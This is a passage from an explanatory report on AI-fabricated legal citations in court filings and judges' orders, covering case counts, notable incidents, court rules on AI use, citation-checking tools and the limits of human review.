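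The number of cases worldwide appears to be falling, but the decline is uncertain because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. His database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The other 944 or so cases in the database date from before 2026. At the end of December 2025, it had only about 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so he has since added roughly 230 older ones, an increase of a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 also grew by a third, it would exceed the current count for the first.

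None of these numbers is an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Invented citations could also decrease while misrepresented ones, which take longer to find, increase.

### When the error is in the judge's order

In 2025, a US federal judge withdrew a decision in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. Lawyers had noticed that it contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases (Weatherbed, *Errors found in US judge's withdrawn decision stink of AI*).

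That July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary order blocking a state law against diversity programmes in schools and universities. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, describes what the Fifth Circuit later found in it:

- 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case
- four phrases attributed to the law that do not appear in its text
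- declarations from four people who are not in the record and may not exist.

The state's lawyers reported errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, removed the first one from the public docket and called the mistakes "clerical". The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity on a draft and that the draft reached the docket without the usual review.

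Simple software could have caught most of these errors without a language model. A program could compare the names in an order with the list of parties, search the statute for every phrase the order quotes from it, and look up each cited case.

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled Wingate's later injunction and ordered a new judge for the case, but imposed no sanction. The ruling mainly hurt the teachers, students and organisations who had sued, because Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The fabrications were one reason for the ruling, but the majority also held that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent.

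False citations can also reach an order through a party. In many US state courts, the winning lawyer writes a proposed order and the judge signs it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) reported an early example, a divorce case in which the order relied on nonexistent cases. It happened again in Georgia in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, where the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order. Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) reports that the appeal court called this "regrettable" in June 2026.

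A California court commissioner signed a dog-visitation order that cited two invented cases. The appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fabricated cases and warned judges to verify authorities before they sign orders, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations*. The law firm AALRR reports that the order stood because the losing party's own lawyer had drafted it and nobody had objected at trial, which meant the party had lost the right to challenge it.

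James Mixon, a senior attorney at another division of the same court, argues for a stricter rule in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026). He says an appeal court should always reverse a decision based on invented authority, without asking whether the error made a difference, because it cannot review reasoning that rests on nothing. His argument is strongest when the invented case was the main reason for the ruling. But in the dog case, an automatic rule would have given a second hearing to the side that drafted the faulty order. An appeal court could instead send the decision back for new reasons, which would make the trial judge address the real law without assuming that the result was wrong.

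### What the rules require

Courts have adopted rules for filers and for themselves. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2026 state rule requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Some judges impose extra duties on individuals. In November 2025, a Delaware magistrate ordered a man without a lawyer to certify any future use of generative AI, although nobody had clearly shown that his filings contained hallucinations, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for everyone but decided against it. Such a certificate gives the court someone's assurance that they checked the filing, but doesn't show which citations they opened.

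The main rules for courts themselves divide the work differently.

| Rule | Checks for accuracy | Checks for bias | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Rule 10.430 (2025) | Take reasonable steps to verify material and correct hallucinated output | Take reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content; no unlawful discrimination | Court staff, and judges in tasks other than deciding cases |
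| England and Wales, guidance for judges (October 2025 edition) | Check any information from an AI tool before relying on it | Watch for bias inherited from training data and correct it | The individual judge |
| China, Supreme People's Court opinions (2022) | Treat AI results only as a reference | Keep discrimination and prejudice out of AI products | The judge for the decision; courts and developers for the system |
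| UNESCO guidelines for courts (2025, voluntary) | Assess a system before and during use, and verify its output | Assess the effect on human rights, including discrimination | Court organisations and individual users |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Test the system and state its accuracy in the instructions | Examine the training and test data for bias | Developers, with human oversight by the court |

None of them sets a maximum error rate or prescribes a particular method, such as a database lookup. The EU comes closest by requiring developers to measure and disclose accuracy, but it lets them choose the measure. A court should therefore ask for recall and the false positive rate for each kind of error.

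California's rule most closely matches the two criteria of legal accuracy and ethicality. It requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy with these duties, and a separate, non-binding standard gives similar advice to judges who use AI to decide cases. "Reasonable steps" is a broad term. For a citation, it could mean looking up the source and reading the passage. For discrimination, it should mean both identity-swap tests and a careful reading.

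The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to facts. Tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, are not included. The Act also exempts some tools that perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. A program that only looks up citations in a judge's finished draft may qualify for this exemption, but one that suggests which provision applies probably would not. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moves the date to December 2, 2027.

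### Systems in use

Chinese courts have gone furthest in building AI drafting into their own software. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions encourage tools that suggest laws and similar cases, draft documents and review them. In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a language-model system that assists judges from the filing of a case to the draft judgment. The Chinese benchmarks discussed earlier tested general and experimental models, so their scores don't show how often the Shenzhen system's drafts cite the wrong article. An outside test would need a sample of the system's drafts from before judges edited them, because published judgments contain only the errors that the judges missed.

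In the United States, the available software mostly checks citations. Free Law Project, the charity behind CourtListener, builds free tools that compare AI-written work with real court records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes these tools. Charlotin has developed a commercial checker called PelAIkan and publishes sample reports from it. These show what the tool can find, but a court also needs to know what it misses. The best independent evidence comes from research prototypes, such as the agents that Liu and colleagues tested, and even those raised many false alarms or missed many errors.

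Output from AI products made for lawyers still needs checking. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Philadelphia fined a lawyer $4,000 in January 2026 for eight fake citations that came from a leading legal research tool. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers. About 57 of those name ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. The counts don't show which kind of tool is riskier, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each.

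### The limits of human review

All the rules rely on a person to catch what the software misses. Review by several people works well only if each of them checks the sources. If three people review a brief independently and each misses a fifth of the errors, fewer than 1% of the errors get past all three, but 20% get through if the second and third don't check because they assume the first did.

The 2026 cases suggest that the second situation is common. The lawyer in *Leiske* relied on a junior colleague and a paralegal. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two of them $3,000 each. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Not fining him seems fair, although his review added nothing.

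A record of the review would help more than another signature. In *Leiske*, Will ordered the lawyer to explain himself and asked who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, which databases the checkers had used, whether lawyers had read the cited text, and whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version. A court could ask its own clerks the same questions before a judge signs. For each citation, the record could name the person who opened the source, the passage they read and the date. A judge with ten minutes could then check three citations at random instead of skimming all of them.

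### Access to the law

Checking is hardest for people without lawyers. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count, or 59%. Many have to rely on free collections such as CourtListener, which have the gaps described earlier.

Canada has solved much of this problem. CanLII, a non-profit website funded by Canadian lawyers through their professional bodies, gives everyone free access to legislation and most court decisions from recent years. Courts also give their decisions neutral citations and numbered paragraphs, so anyone can check a pinpoint citation in a minute or two.

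People still have to check AI-written legal text. In *Zhang v. Chen*, a 2024 case in British Columbia, a lawyer cited two cases in a court filing that ChatGPT had invented, although a free search would have exposed them. Developers of automatic checkers can't simply download the collection of CanLII, a free Canadian legal database, to use as a reference, because its terms forbid bulk copying. Courts could remove this obstacle by publishing their decisions in bulk, in a form that programs can read.

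### Confidential files and judicial independence

The harder checks need more confidential information. A program can test whether Article 577 of the Civil Code exists by sending only the name of the law and the article number. It needs the facts of the case to test whether the article applies, and it may need the whole file to screen for selective treatment of witnesses. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two covered by a court's protective order and records with employees' medical details. California's rule requires court policies to forbid such uploads. Under the English guidance, judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published. A court can reduce the risk by sending only citations to outside databases and running the other checks on its own computers.

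Flags on a judge's wording are advice if only the judge sees them, but they become supervision if the court's president sees them too. A judge who wants promotion may then delete a sentence about women of 50 because a program marked it as a stereotype, even if the sentence was accurate and necessary. The 2022 Chinese opinions let judges decline AI assistance at any time, but they also support software that warns when a judgment departs from similar cases, as part of court management. This software may catch errors, but it may also flag the first judgment to treat a group fairly.

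Keeping every flag private also has a drawback, because a prejudiced judge can ignore them all. One compromise would be to show individual flags only to the judge and give administrators totals for the whole court, which would still reveal whether judges need training or clearer guidance on a type of case. Appeal courts could continue to review the wording of particular judgments after giving both parties a chance to argue about it.
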